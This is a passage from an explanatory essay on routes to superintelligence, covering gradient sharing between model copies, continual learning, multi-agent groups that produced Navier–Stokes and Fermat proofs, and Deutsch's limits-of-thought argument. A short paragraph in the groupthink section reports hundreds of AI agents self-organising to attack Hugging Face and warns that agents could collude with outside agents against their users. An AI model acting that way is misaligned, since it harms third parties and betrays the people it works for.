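In *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?* (2023), the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, contrasts this with learning in a brain or in analog hardware. What an analog system learns depends on the quirks of the device it runs on, so the knowledge is lost when the device fails. A younger system can learn to imitate the outputs of an older one, but that is slow, as it is for human students.

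Copies can also share what they learn while they are still learning. During training, a company gives each of K copies a different batch of text. Each copy computes a gradient, a list of how fast its error on that batch would rise if each weight rose. The copies then average their gradients and all make the same change:

new weights = old weights − η × (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_K) / K

Here g₁ to g_K are the gradients and η sets the step size. The copies started identical and made the same change, so they remain identical, and each benefits from K batches after processing only one. In the abstract of a 2025 talk, published on the University of Bristol's *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture* page, Hinton says averaging makes these systems "millions of times more efficient than us at sharing information".

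However, averaging gradients across copies dilutes rare lessons. If only one copy in 10,000 encounters an unusual case, its gradient makes up a ten-thousandth of the update. Averaging also requires the copies to have matching weights, so models with different designs have to share text or records of what they did instead.

Records are easy to store and replay, but Genewein and colleagues warn that watching someone else's decisions may not be enough to learn how to make them. Suppose an engineer skips a safety test because a colleague told her by phone that he had already run it. The log shows the skipped test but not the call. A model trained on that log could learn to skip tests that nobody has run.

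### A trillion weights and fifty years of speech

In an interview excerpted in CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*, Hinton says that copies of a model with a trillion connections exchange on the order of a trillion bits when they average the changes to those connections. Coupé, Oh and colleagues (2019) estimate in *Different languages, similar encoding efficiency* that speech carries about 39 bits a second, with little difference between languages. At that rate, a person who talked for eight hours a day would convey about 1.1 million bits daily and about 20 billion bits in fifty years.

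The size of the advantage depends on how many bits one counts for each weight:

| Bits counted per weight | Total for a trillion weights | Multiple of fifty years' speech |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (Hinton's round figure) | 1 trillion | 50 |
| 2 to 4 (estimated storage capacity) | 2 to 4 trillion | 100 to 200 |
| 16 (a common number format) | 16 trillion | 780 |

If each weight takes up 16 bits, a person would have to talk eight hours a day for about 39,000 years to say as much as the copies exchange in one update. That figure is based on the size of the file, but a model can't fill all of it with knowledge. *Forgetting in Language Models* (Marek, Cho and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that modern language models can store about 2 to 4 bits of information per weight.

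Even the lower figures compare how many bits are sent, not how much is understood. A short sentence such as "the reaction needs water" can redirect a year of research because the listener already knows so much chemistry. Most of what a set of weights contains is irrelevant to any given problem, and identical copies already share nearly all of it before they exchange anything. People communicate through books, diagrams and demonstrations as well as speech. The comparison still shows that copies can pass on knowledge nobody has put into words, which people do only slowly, by working side by side.

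Being able to communicate only a little at a time may even have benefits. Lawrence (2025), a computer scientist at Cambridge, estimates that humans communicate at about 2,000 bits a minute and machines at billions. According to Genewein and colleagues, he argues that this limit leads people to develop deep models of the world and useful abstractions, and that machines without it may not develop them. Genewein and colleagues reply that models trained on human text seem to pick up human abstractions to some degree, though that may not be enough.

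### What a released model can keep

Companies build a model by averaging gradients, but its weights normally stay fixed after release. If an agent discovers on Monday that a laboratory instrument gives false readings in humid weather, a fresh copy on Tuesday won't have that information unless somebody has saved it and put it in the copy's prompt.

*Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys research on continual learning, the ability to keep learning from experience without losing earlier knowledge. A system can store what it learns in its weights, in an external memory or in its context window, which is the text the model can take into account as it writes. Changes to the weights last, but making them takes a lot of computation. Writing to an external memory takes little computation, but the system has to retrieve the right entry when it needs it. The context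 window is the quickest to use and the least permanent.

Context windows now hold a million tokens or more. At 41 tokens a second, the average rate in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes run, an agent's own output would fill a million tokens in under seven hours. Models also use long texts unevenly, so a fact may have little effect because of where it appears. Some agents therefore summarise their earlier work to free up space. Hou and colleagues warn that an agent can then undo a hard-won optimisation because the summary left out the reason for it.

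Developers have built several kinds of memory. *Continual Learning Bench (2026)* tests frontier models such as Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4. Its systems include one that keeps the entire history in context, one in which the agent updates a notepad at every turn, and one that updates a playbook after each task.

Memory of this kind can help a great deal. In *Learning on the Job (2026)*, agents with fixed weights stored feedback on their past attempts and consulted it later. Mistral Large's success rate on a single trial was 2.6 times as high with the feedback as without it, and Claude Sonnet 5's was 1.6 times as high. A different model could also use the stored feedback, so sharing doesn't always require identical weights. But the experiment covered one domain with recurring situations, and the feedback was always correct, whereas in real use it often arrives late or is wrong.

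*Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents (2026)* gives a more pessimistic assessment, that current agents "cannot reliably improve from experience over long deployments". The two findings are compatible because, over a long deployment, a memory store fills up with outdated and low-quality notes, and retrieval gets worse. A useful memory therefore has to delete entries as well as add them.

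### Writing new knowledge into the weights

Further training makes learning last, but it can damage what the model already knew, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. The same weights serve many purposes, so a change that improves one skill can worsen another. Hou and colleagues report that Luo and colleagues found that models lost knowledge, reasoning and reading comprehension as they were fine-tuned on a series of tasks. Among models of one to seven billion weights, the larger ones lost more. Other experiments showed damage to safety training. Some of the damage may be recoverable, since Zheng and colleagues found that models often keep the underlying knowledge and lose only the ability to apply it to the task.

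Marek and colleagues tested a simple remedy for forgetting. Before training a model on something new, they had it generate text like its original training data. They then trained it on the new material while penalising changes in its predictions on the generated text. They first tried a version of this on a tiny model with two million weights, which learned addition, reversing digits, sorting digits and modular addition in turn. Ordinary training destroyed its accuracy on the earlier tasks, but including its own generated examples in training eliminated the forgetting. The penalty also prevented almost all forgetting when they taught a Llama model with about a billion weights to write Verilog, a language for designing chips.

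The remedy fails when the model has little capacity left. Marek and colleagues trained a model of six million weights on 17,000 tokens per weight, mostly in English, and then tried to improve its Spanish. Its Spanish improved only as its English got worse. At a given level of performance, larger models forgot less. This seems to conflict with the finding of Luo and colleagues, but their larger models may have forgotten more simply because they had more to forget. Results from such small models may not carry over to frontier models.

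Spare capacity also costs money. Small models are cheap to run, so companies often train them on far more text (up to 60,000 tokens per weight) than would be efficient if training were the only cost. A model trained this way may have little capacity left to learn anything new. A larger model would have more, but the same chips could run fewer copies of it.

Researchers at Georgia Tech tried to teach models about events after their training. Their method, Synapse, uses a second model to turn the new facts into news articles, questions, and examples of right and wrong answers. Inc. Russia reports that the method raised Gemma 3's accuracy on invented events set between 2030 and 2035 to 79 percent, compared with 54 percent for one of the best alternatives. Updated models sometimes got exact numbers wrong, such as the wind speed of a fictional hurricane, and an ordinary database search did better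 on such details.

A preprint from November 2026 describes a model with 27 billion weights that edited its own weights without any training. According to The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026), the best edit raised its score on unseen maths problems from 57.2 to 63.8 percent. Each session began again from the original weights, so the gains didn't accumulate, and three smaller models either made no edit or made edits that broke them. Nobody had replicated the result. It is an early sign that a model might change itself with little computation, but it is far from continual learning.

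### Scarce data and recycled text

Models need far more text than people do. Marek and colleagues put the most efficient amount of training at 7 to 20 tokens per weight, so a model with a trillion weights would need up to 20 trillion tokens. Eight hours of speech a day for fifty years comes to about 1.7 billion tokens, less than a ten-thousandth of 20 trillion.

This comparison is somewhat unfair to the models, because people also learn from sight, touch and action, and inherit a brain shaped by evolution. The models also end up with more knowledge. Hinton told the journalist Scott Pelley, in an exchange quoted by Digital Scholarship, that the largest chatbots had about a trillion connections, against about 100 trillion in a brain, yet held far more knowledge than any person. He takes this as a sign that they have a better way of getting knowledge into their connections. His argument is about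 storage, though, and a system can store knowledge compactly but still need a great many examples to acquire it.

In research, the need for data matters most where data is scarce. A doctor may learn something important from the first twenty patients with a new disease. A model can also use twenty case reports in its prompt, but making the lesson permanent is harder.

Models can write their own training text, but rare knowledge can be lost and errors can accumulate from one model to the next, a problem known as model collapse. Suppose a rare finding appears in one of every thousand texts a model writes, and a company trains the next model on a thousand of them. There is a 37 percent chance that none of those texts mentions the finding. If none does, the next model never learns it, and neither does any later model trained only on its predecessor's output. Real training sets are far larger,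 but they also contain far rarer findings.

The danger comes from training a model only on its own output, so the remedies add something from outside. In the experiments by Marek and colleagues, self-generated text preserved old knowledge while the new knowledge came from real data. Synapse likewise starts from facts that the model doesn't have. A company can also check the model's output and reward only what passes. This works for code that a computer can run and maths problems with known answers, but less well for writing or long-term planning, where no automatic check exists. Hou and colleagues note that training on a model's own scored attempts tends to cause less forgetting than training on examples from elsewhere. Genewein and colleagues think that experience from simulations and the real world may let companies get past a shortage of human text fairly smoothly.

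### Is this the main bottleneck?

Some researchers regard the lack of continual learning as the main obstacle between current systems and AGI, because notes and long prompts can't replace skills built up through practice. Others see it as an engineering problem and think a system of several models could behave just like one that learns, given enough context, memory and computing power. Hou and colleagues think memory and tools already partly make up for the lack of continual learning, but that people still maintain much of both by hand, and that what a system gathers for one project often doesn't transfer to another.

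The engineering view looks strongest in mathematics. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes run lasted less than four days, so the agents had little earlier work to keep track of. Much of what they needed was already in print, and a proof can usually be written down in full. Laboratory experiments, by contrast, may take months, and much of what an experienced chemist knows about why they fail isn't in any paper. An agent that couldn't retain such lessons would have to keep relearning them, however capable it was.

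If somebody solves the problem, the gain could be very large. Hou and colleagues cite the argument that a model could then pool what all its copies learn, so one system would in effect learn every job. A million copies that each worked for one day would gather 4,000 working years of experience, at 250 days a year, though much of it would be repetitive.

For AI systems to keep learning and share what they learn, developers need a way to update weights from a few examples without erasing older knowledge, and models with spare capacity. They also need a reliable way to tell good lessons from bad ones. Human colleagues can disagree with a mistaken teacher, but a bad update would reach every copy of a model at once, and the copies' later work could reinforce the error.

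Frequent sharing would also keep the copies similar, with the same blind spots. Operators could let several groups of copies learn separately and exchange only checked results. This would be slower than averaging weights, and the groups would have to explain their findings to one another in words, much as human research groups do.

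## Groups of AI agents working on one problem

A group of agents that divides up a problem and shares its results might solve problems that no single agent could. Bostrom's collective superintelligence is the extreme case. Genewein and colleagues list large collectives of agents as one of four possible paths from AGI to ASI, along with larger models, new kinds of AI and AI that improves itself. In autumn 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each described a very large group of agents that completed a mathematical proof. It is much less clear how far the groups' size explains their success.

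### When a group outdoes its best member

People often gain from working together because they know different things, as Hoff, Mazor and Faggin did when they built the microprocessor. Copies of one model gain little this way because they start with the same knowledge, but they can still divide the work. One agent can hold only as much text as fits in its context window. If 1,000 agents each hold a million tokens about a different part of a project, the group holds a billion.

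A group also gets more attempts at a problem, but how much this helps depends on whether anyone can recognise a correct answer. Suppose three agents each have a 40 percent chance of solving a problem, and their errors are independent. If software can check the answers, the group needs only one success, which has a 78 percent chance (1 − 0.6³). If nobody can check and the agents vote on a yes-or-no question, the majority is right only 35 percent of the time, worse than one agent alone. Voting helps only when each agent is right more than half the time. If each is right 70 percent of the time, a majority of three is right 78 percent of the time.

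Laughlin, Hatch and colleagues (2006), in *Groups Perform Better Than the Best Individuals on Letters-to-Numbers Problems*, asked students to work out which letter stood for which digit. Groups of three, four or five did better than the best of the same number of people working alone. Pairs only matched the better of two individuals, and groups of five did no better than groups of three.

Larger studies of science give less clear results. *The Increasing Dominance of Teams in Production of Knowledge* (Wuchty, Jones and Uzzi, 2007) examined 19.9 million papers and 2.1 million patents and found that teams' work is typically cited more than individuals' work. *Large Teams Develop and Small Teams Disrupt Science and Technology* (Wu, Wang and Evans, 2019) found that small teams more often introduce new ideas, while large teams tend to develop existing ones. Both findings are correlations, so team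 size may not be the cause. Large teams may, for example, take on projects whose goals are already clear.

### The cost of coordination

If every agent in a group of n talks to every other agent, n(n − 1)/2 pairs have to communicate. Ten agents form 45 pairs, and 10,000 form about 50 million. Agents can post messages on a shared board instead, but they still have to read one another's posts. If each of 10,000 agents posts one 100-token note, an agent that reads them all takes in a million tokens, which may fill its context window.

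Economists summarise such losses with an exponent, λ, so that a group of n produces n^λ times as much as one worker. If λ is 1, nobody gets in anyone else's way. Understanding AI, a newsletter, reports that the Oxford researcher Toby Ord estimates λ at between 0.5 and 0.7 for groups of agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which he says is much like economists' estimates for human teams. If λ stays the same as groups grow, the estimate implies these outputs:

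| Agents | Pairs | Output if λ = 0.5 | Output if λ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 3 | 5 |
| 100 | 4,950 | 10 | 25 |
| 1,000 | 499,500 | 32 | 126 |
| 10,000 | about 50 million | 100 | 631 |

This means that a group of 10,000 agents wastes between 94 and 99 percent of its effort (L in the opening formula). A group would need 2.7 to 4 times as many agents to finish a job twice as fast. That may well be worthwhile for an urgent result, but it is an inefficient way to get more work done.

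Agents that work on separate problems avoid most of this overhead. In late November 2026, an engineering student in France opened Left to Solve, a website where volunteers' agents choose from tens of thousands of open mathematical problems. The agents could work separately because none needed another's result. Within days the site reported 2,616 solutions, according to the Tom's Guide article *AI agents reportedly solved more than 2,600 math problems in a weekend*. Many of the problems were little known and came from an online encyclopedia of number sequences, and some agents proved statements that had been mistranslated into Lean.

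A group working on a single large problem can cut the number of conversations by appointing a lead. A lead with 999 helpers needs only 999 conversations to reach everyone, but if it spends a minute on each, one round takes more than 16 hours. Large groups therefore need a way for helpers to find useful work without asking the lead.

### How OpenAI ran the Navier–Stokes effort

The Navier–Stokes problem is to determine whether the speed of a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can grow without limit in a finite time. It is one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million prizes in 2000. The institute's official description lists four statements, labelled A to D, and a proof of any one would settle the problem. The motion always stays smooth under A and B, and can break down under C and D.

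On 1 September 2026, after hearing rumours that somebody had solved two of the prize problems, OpenAI set groups of agents to work on all the open ones and on several easier questions. Agents could read a stored copy of the internet, run code and exchange messages within their group. Different groups received different versions of a problem, so some tried to prove that the fluid stays smooth and others that it doesn't.

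The agents first succeeded on an easier question. Nearly 100 of them worked for about 50 hours and showed that the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity, can break down even when no outside force acts on the fluid. OpenAI's researchers then decided that Navier–Stokes was the most promising of the prize problems, so they moved agents to it from the others and gave them the Euler solution. During the effort, they also replaced the model with a version that had more training.

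The researchers encouraged groups to try different approaches. Later, they used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the most useful findings from each group and put them into new prompts for the others. The group that found the solution had received such a prompt. Working separately gave the groups time to develop different ideas, and the exchange let one group build on another's progress. But people chose when to share findings and where to send the agents, so the run doesn't show that 10,000 agents could have organised the search themselves.

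The agents sent few messages for a group of their size. The 2.7 million messages come to about 270 per agent, or three an hour, and the agents wrote some 48,000 tokens for every message. If every pair among 10,000 agents had exchanged one message, the total would have been 18 times as high. These averages are rough, since one message may have gone to many agents. The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026) reports that the effort grew from around 100 agents to as many as 10,000, so the 880,000 agent-hours calculated earlier are an upper limit.

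Noam Brown, who works on groups of agents at OpenAI, credits the success mainly to a very powerful new model. He said he "wouldn't even attribute 10% of the credit to multi-agent", Understanding AI reports. He also said that 1,000 agents might have done nearly as well. OpenAI hasn't tested this because running thousands of agents is so expensive.

If Ord's range for λ of 0.5 to 0.7 applies here, a tenth of the agents would have needed 12 to 18 days instead of about four, but only a third to a half as many agent-hours. The range comes from a different model and different tasks, so the true figures could be quite different. If it is roughly right, the main benefit of OpenAI's larger group was that it finished sooner.

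### Who deserves the credit, and does the proof hold?

OpenAI announced its result on 8 September, twelve hours after a rival announcement by Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University. He and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had solved several closely related problems with help from AI models. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, they had a Lean-verified proof about the Euler equations by 22 August. They had planned to write it up more elegantly but published early because word of their progress had reached OpenAI.

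The pair had used Codex as well as Anthropic's Claude, and their Codex sessions contained drafts of the work. Buckmaster asked OpenAI whether its model had access to the sessions or had learned from them in training. According to The Pioneer, he said OpenAI told him that the model had not looked up user data, but that the company didn't answer his question about training. He added that he was making no accusation.

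OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw any of the pair's work before the pair released it. It thinks de-identified data from their use of its products is unlikely to have helped improve its models, but it can't rule this out. It acknowledges that they came first on the Euler equations with an outside force, and says its own Euler proof covers the case without one. Outsiders can't settle the matter without knowing what was in the training data. According to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026), the dispute raises the question of whether researchers can safely use AI companies' tools on unpublished discoveries. If they decide they can't, they will lose some of the help these tools could give.

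Both teams also drew heavily on the work of two mathematicians in Madrid, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. Their method stacks infinitely many layers, each a well-behaved solution, to build a solution that breaks down. The prize problem requires the combined outside force to be smooth, and in their version it was not. Quanta Magazine reports that both AI-assisted teams appear to have overcome this obstacle. Charles Fefferman of Princeton University, who wrote the official description of the problem, called Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa the heroes of the story. The agents therefore had a promising human strategy and a rumour that the problem might be within reach.

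OpenAI's proof establishes statements C and D, in which a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. It leaves open whether a fluid without that force can also break down. Lean has verified the proof, but people still have to confirm that the statement in Lean matches the official problem. Fefferman said he was thrilled that the problem was solved. Other reports were more cautious. Shortly after the announcement, International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours* noted that nobody had independently verified the proof and that the Clay Institute had not accepted it.

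Official acceptance will be slow even if nobody finds a fault. According to TechRadar's *Claude helps Anthropic mathematician solve a 167-year-old math problem*, the prize rules require two years of scrutiny, so acceptance can come in September 2028 at the earliest. OpenAI says it won't claim the money. Mathematicians also have plenty of other work to check. Mint's *AI may have solved the most important problem in mathematics* reported in November that AI had solved hundreds of long-standing problems since September, producing thousands of pages of proofs.

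### Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours

Anthropic's agents worked on Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. Andrew Wiles had already published the first correct proof in 1995. The agents had to write a proof in Lean so that a computer could check every step.

Dozens of agents first did this in September 2026. Anthropic reports that several early attempts failed because the agents lost track of the state of the project, and DAPLab's *Prove2Me* (2026) reports that they also duplicated work. The effort succeeded after Anthropic moved it to Prove2Me, a platform that researchers at Columbia University had designed for writing proofs in Lean. Prove2Me keeps a graph that links each statement to the smaller statements its proof depends on. An agent could ask which unproved statements were ready,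 work on one in a separate file and search for results to reuse. A researcher gave occasional instructions, such as which theorem to finish first.

The final proof used 29,500 of the 30,300 theorems the agents proved, so very little finished work was wasted. These figures leave out proofs that the agents started but couldn't finish.

In November, Anthropic tried again with 1,000 agents, without Prove2Me and without a researcher to direct them. Martin (2026) describes the set-up in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*. One agent led the other 999. Each had its own virtual machine, because when 100 agents shared one machine, more than half of the runs had to stop or restart after memory, disk space or processing power ran out. The agents shared a code repository and an empty database, and Anthropic didn't tell them how to organise either.

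A Russian news report, *Anthropic заставила 1000 ИИ-агентов самостоятельно восстановить доказательство теоремы Ферма за 28,7 часа*, describes how the lead agent organized the work. In the first ten minutes, it created five database tables for assigning tasks, posting plans, exchanging notes, tracking subtasks and recording finished work. It then divided the 60 statements the team had to prove among groups of 16 or 17 helpers. After 27 minutes the team had proved three. The helpers considered 47 of the others too hard for the time available, so the lead set those aside and moved nearly everyone to the remaining ten, which took about 70 minutes.

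When the team returned to the hard statements, helpers increasingly created their own subtasks and took on new ones without waiting for the lead. The hardest statement was the Langlands–Tunnell theorem, which Wiles's proof relies on. One agent had earlier estimated the chance of finishing it at less than 1 percent. Once nearly everything else was done, the lead assigned about 750 helpers to it. They kept splitting pieces that were too large until agents could prove the parts in parallel, which produced a tree of 2,418 subtasks up to ten levels deep. They finished the theorem after 28.4 hours, and Lean verified the whole proof 18 minutes later.

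| | September 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | dozens | 1,000 |
| Time | 11 days | 28.7 hours |
| Output tokens | about 6 billion | about 2 billion |
| Lines of Lean | 13 million | about 1.9 million |
| Model | roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1 | early version of Claude Fable 5.2 |
| Coordination | Prove2Me and a researcher | a lead agent and a shared database |

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) gives a public price of $40 per million output tokens. At that price, two billion tokens would cost about $80,000, not counting the text the agents read.

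The second run was about nine times as fast, but too much else changed for the comparison to measure the effect of more agents. The model was newer. The agents also received a list of 59 intermediate statements with definitions of their terms, a one-sentence outline of the usual proof, and 47 lemmas (smaller results) that the September run had already proved. Finding good intermediate steps is much of the hardest planning in a large project, and the November agents didn't have to do it. They had no internet access, so they couldn't look up the September proof that Anthropic had published.

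The speedup also looks small for a team at least ten times as large that wrote only a third as much text. If the agents had written at the same speed as before and never waited for one another, the time should have fallen about thirtyfold. Waiting for Lean, failed attempts and steps that depended on earlier ones could explain the difference. Martin calls the run a toy experiment, but it is still good evidence that current agents can set up a workable organisation with ordinary software tools. Anthropic's agents had failed to do this without Prove2Me in the earlier attempts.

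A small group can also accomplish a lot with a good record of the work. In three days, Anthropic researchers used three personal Claude subscriptions and Prove2Me to formalise Vinogradov's theorem, that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes.

### Comparing groups with single agents

An experiment can measure what a group adds only if it compares the group with a single agent that has the same model and the same amount of computing. Many comparisons don't do this. *Multi-Agent Systems Scale Research via Parallel Agents* reports that in an internal Anthropic test, a group with Claude Opus 4 as lead and Claude Sonnet 4 as helpers beat a single Opus 4 by 90.2 percent on research questions. The questions suited parallel work, such as finding the board members of every information technology company in the S&P 500. But on BrowseComp, a test of finding information on the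 web, the number of tokens used explained 80 percent of the variation in results. UT Austin's *Parallel subagents* says that work with several agents can cost up to about 15 times as much as an ordinary chat. Much of the group's advantage may therefore come from using more tokens, which a single agent could do too.

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team in 180 configurations, using models from three companies and keeping tools and token budgets equal. On financial analysis, which divides into separate questions, a team with a central coordinator did 80.9 percent better than one agent. On a planning task where each step changed what was possible next, every kind of team did 39 to 70 percent worse than one agent. The agents in a team used part of their limited token budget on messages, and none had the full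 line of reasoning in its own context. Using a team also tended to help less, or to make results worse, once a single agent could solve more than about 45 percent of the tasks.

Those models were from 2025, and companies have since trained their models to work together. OpenAI now trains some models alongside other agents and gives them tools for sending messages. Brown said that this was very difficult, because the earlier reasoning models had learned to think alone and messages from other agents disrupted their work. The losses that Kim and colleagues measured may be smaller for newer models, but better training can't remove the basic problem with tasks whose steps depend on one another, because an agent can't start a step until the one it builds on is finished.

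Understanding AI describes two newer sets of results. In Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 5.5, most of the gain came from increasing the number of agents from one to ten. A group of 100 did far better than groups of 10 or 30 when all had two hours, but the smaller groups caught up when they had more time. This supports Brown's view that adding agents mainly produces the same result sooner.

A September 2026 study by Microsoft Research and UC Berkeley points the other way. On certain benchmarks, groups scored higher than single agents even when the single agents had plenty of time and resources, and on one task only a group finished. Groups helped most on long tasks where the agents could check their progress. The study covers only a few tasks, so it is uncertain how widely this holds. But a single agent that runs for a very long time may eventually lose track of what it has done, and a group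 with a shared record could then finish work that the single agent never would.

Software also shows that a group can produce a lot and still fall short on quality. In early 2026 the coding company Cursor had a large group of agents build a web browser from scratch. Lin, in *Agent swarms and the new model economics*, calls it a successful proof of concept that fell far short of polished software. A browser has thousands of parts that must work well together, and testing each part separately won't catch every fault in how they combine.

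### Groupthink and copied mistakes

In groupthink, members of a group stop looking for faults in an idea because the others seem to accept it. Copies of one model may be especially prone to this, because they are likely to find the same arguments convincing. If a model misreads one question in five in a way that all its copies share, a vote among a million copies will still be wrong at least a fifth of the time. The votes will also be nearly unanimous, so the wrong answers will look reliable.

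The Fermat run had a mild example of shared misjudgement. Its helpers thought that 47 statements were too hard for the time available, but the lead came back to them and the team proved them all in little more than a day. If the lead had accepted the helpers' judgement as final, the run would have failed.

Errors can also spread when agents build on one another's results. If each of the 2,418 subtasks in the Langlands–Tunnell tree had a 99.9 percent chance of being right, and errors were independent, there would be only a 9 percent chance that all of them were right. Lean prevented this by checking every piece. In experiments by Kim and colleagues, errors grew 17.2-fold when agents worked independently and unchecked, compared with 4.4-fold under a central coordinator. A coordinator evidently helps, but it is much less reliable than a proof checker.

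Harmful aims can spread through a group of agents, as false results can. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They formed teams and divided up the work without being told to. Understanding AI warns that agents trained to collaborate might also cooperate with outside agents that try to turn them against their users' interests. An operator who wants agents to cooperate closely must therefore ensure that some will refuse or report a bad plan.

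Operators can reduce sameness among agents by mixing models from different companies, by keeping groups apart until each has developed an approach, as OpenAI did, or by assigning some agents to look for faults in the others' work. These measures take time and computing, and models that learned from much of the same text may still overlook some of the same things. Human groups have similar problems. Most mathematicians who worked on breakdowns in fluid equations used computer simulations, while Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa took a different approach.

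Similarity between agents can even help them coordinate. Copies of one model use terms in the same way and tend to organise work similarly, so they need to explain less to each other. They also have no careers to protect, so they can share unfinished ideas without competing for credit. Buckmaster and Alpöge, by contrast, published sooner than they wanted because they had a rival, and Buckmaster described one of their three papers as "AI slop".

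### What a productive group needs

The kind of problem matters at least as much as the number of agents. It has to divide into parts that agents can work on separately, and the agents need a reliable way to check each part and fit it into the whole. They also need a shared record of what is done and what is ready to start, training in using messages well, and enough variety to escape a bad approach. A person or a lead agent has to notice when a line of work is failing and move the agents to another.

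Mathematics meets these conditions unusually well, because software can check the parts and a lemma stays true wherever the group uses it. But even in mathematics, both large groups had help finding the parts. The Fermat team received its 59 intermediate statements, and the Navier–Stokes agents had earlier human work and a solution to the Euler problem. Many research problems come with no such help. A biologist who wants to know why a disease begins may not know which questions to divide among 1,000 agents until years of work have ruled out most of them.

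A better test would give groups of 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 agents the same unsolved problems, without supplying any intermediate steps. Each group would use the same model and the same total number of tokens. If the larger groups solved problems that the single agent couldn't solve even with far more time, that would be strong evidence that groups add ability as well as speed.

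## Whether some thinking lies beyond human reach

Faster chips, more copies, shared learning and good organisation all produce more of the kind of thinking people can already do. Bostrom's quality superintelligence would also have to think better than people. That is possible only if there are ideas people could never reach, or problems on which even the best human thinking falls far short of what the evidence allows. The physicist David Deutsch thinks no idea is beyond human reach. Other sceptics think that in most fields people are already close to the best any mind could do.

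### Deutsch's argument

Deutsch (2019), in *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, replies to the worry that people will be to machines as insects are to people. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel later questioned him about the argument in Patel's interview *David Deutsch*. It has four premises:

1. Thinking is a form of computation, and a brain is a physical object that computes.
2. A computer with a suitable set of basic operations is universal, which means that it can run any program that any other computer can run, given enough time and memory. Brains are universal in this sense.
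3. People can add speed and memory with technology, including the technology that the machines themselves use.
4. Creating explanations is a single ability. A mind has it or lacks it, and there is no higher ability that would let some minds explain what other explainers never could.

Deutsch concludes that machines can exceed people only in speed and memory, and only until people use the same hardware to catch up.

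The premises about computation are the safest. An old phone could run a program written for a supercomputer if it had enough storage and time. In an essay reproduced by the Oxford Martin School, Deutsch also uses universality to argue that AGI is possible, because a program could in principle emulate any physical object, including a brain, to any desired precision. Roger Penrose disagrees because he suspects that consciousness depends on physics no computer can reproduce. Patel accepted the premises about computation but doubted that anyone could expand a brain's speed and memory so easily.

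The premise about explanations is harder to defend. The astronomer Martin Rees has speculated that human brains may be unable to understand parts of reality, just as a chimpanzee can't understand quantum theory. *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, an online discussion, quotes Deutsch's answer from his book *The Beginning of Infinity*. Deutsch argues that if people lack only speed or memory, computers can supply them. If people lack something else, he thinks Rees is claiming that the world isn't explicable, which Deutsch considers no better than an appeal to the supernatural.

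But Rees suggested that those parts of reality might have an explanation that human brains can't grasp, not that they have none. Quantum theory can be explained, even though no chimpanzee will ever explain it. Deutsch is also more tentative in the book than his conclusion suggests. He calls it a guess that every true AI would be a general explainer, and allows that there could be several levels of universality, though he knows of no plausible argument for them. One participant in the discussion points out that such an argument would be hard to find, because people couldn't think of an idea that was beyond them and would at most notice that they were confused.

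### One token in 63,000 years

A person with pencil and paper can follow the steps of any program, including one that runs a language model. A model that uses a trillion weights for each token needs about two trillion operations to produce one token, a multiplication and an addition for each weight. A person doing one operation a second, without sleep, would need about 63,000 years. Many large models use only a few percent of their weights for each token, which might reduce the time to 2,000 years. If all eight billion people on Earth could divide the full two trillion operations perfectly, each would do 250 and they would finish the token in a little over four minutes.

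People doing the model's calculations by hand would get the same token as the chips, so Deutsch is right that the computation is within human reach in principle. But this matters very little for productivity, because one person would need longer than mammals have existed to produce a proof of a few thousand tokens this way, which puts the proof out of reach in practice.

The eight billion also wouldn't understand what they had written. The philosopher John Searle described a similar case, the Chinese room, in which someone answers questions in Chinese by following rules without knowing any Chinese. A participant in the online discussion applies this to Einstein, who reportedly said that he and his pencil were cleverer than he was alone. The pencil helped because the important results went back into Einstein's head, where he could reason with them. A small child, by contrast, could learn the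 symbol manipulations of Boolean logic without any idea why anyone would want to do them.

Another participant objects, fairly, that Deutsch never equated computing with understanding. He treats the ability to explain as a separate kind of universality. That separation means the theorem about computers doesn't support the claim about explanations, which needs its own evidence. The best evidence is probably that people have explained quantum theory and much else that evolution can't have prepared them for.

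### The same range, a different output

Patel asked whether everyone could have invented quantum computing, given that 21 to 24 percent of Americans in one literacy survey couldn't do tasks such as totalling a bank deposit slip. Deutsch answered that, apart from brain damage, such differences come from people's software, meaning their knowledge, interests and culture. Patel replied that identical twins raised in different families have very similar IQ scores, which suggests that the differences between people come from hardware. Deutsch thinks such studies can't control for everything that affects how adults treat a child.

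Even if Deutsch is right about this, minds with the same range can differ enormously in what they produce because of differences in software. In his account of prehistory, people were fully able to create explanations but invented almost nothing for hundreds of thousands of years, because their cultures suppressed new ideas. He also contrasts ancient Athens with the rest of the world at the time. A machine with better habits of thought than any living person could therefore have a much higher v, the value of an hour's thought in the opening formula, even if people could afterwards follow every idea it had.

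Deutsch's argument covers only machines that really create explanations, and he would need to be convinced that a language model does. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, proposed a test in which a future model solves quantum gravity and explains why it chose that problem and how it solved it. Asked about this test, Deutsch said that passing it would be convincing evidence of general intelligence, according to The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*.

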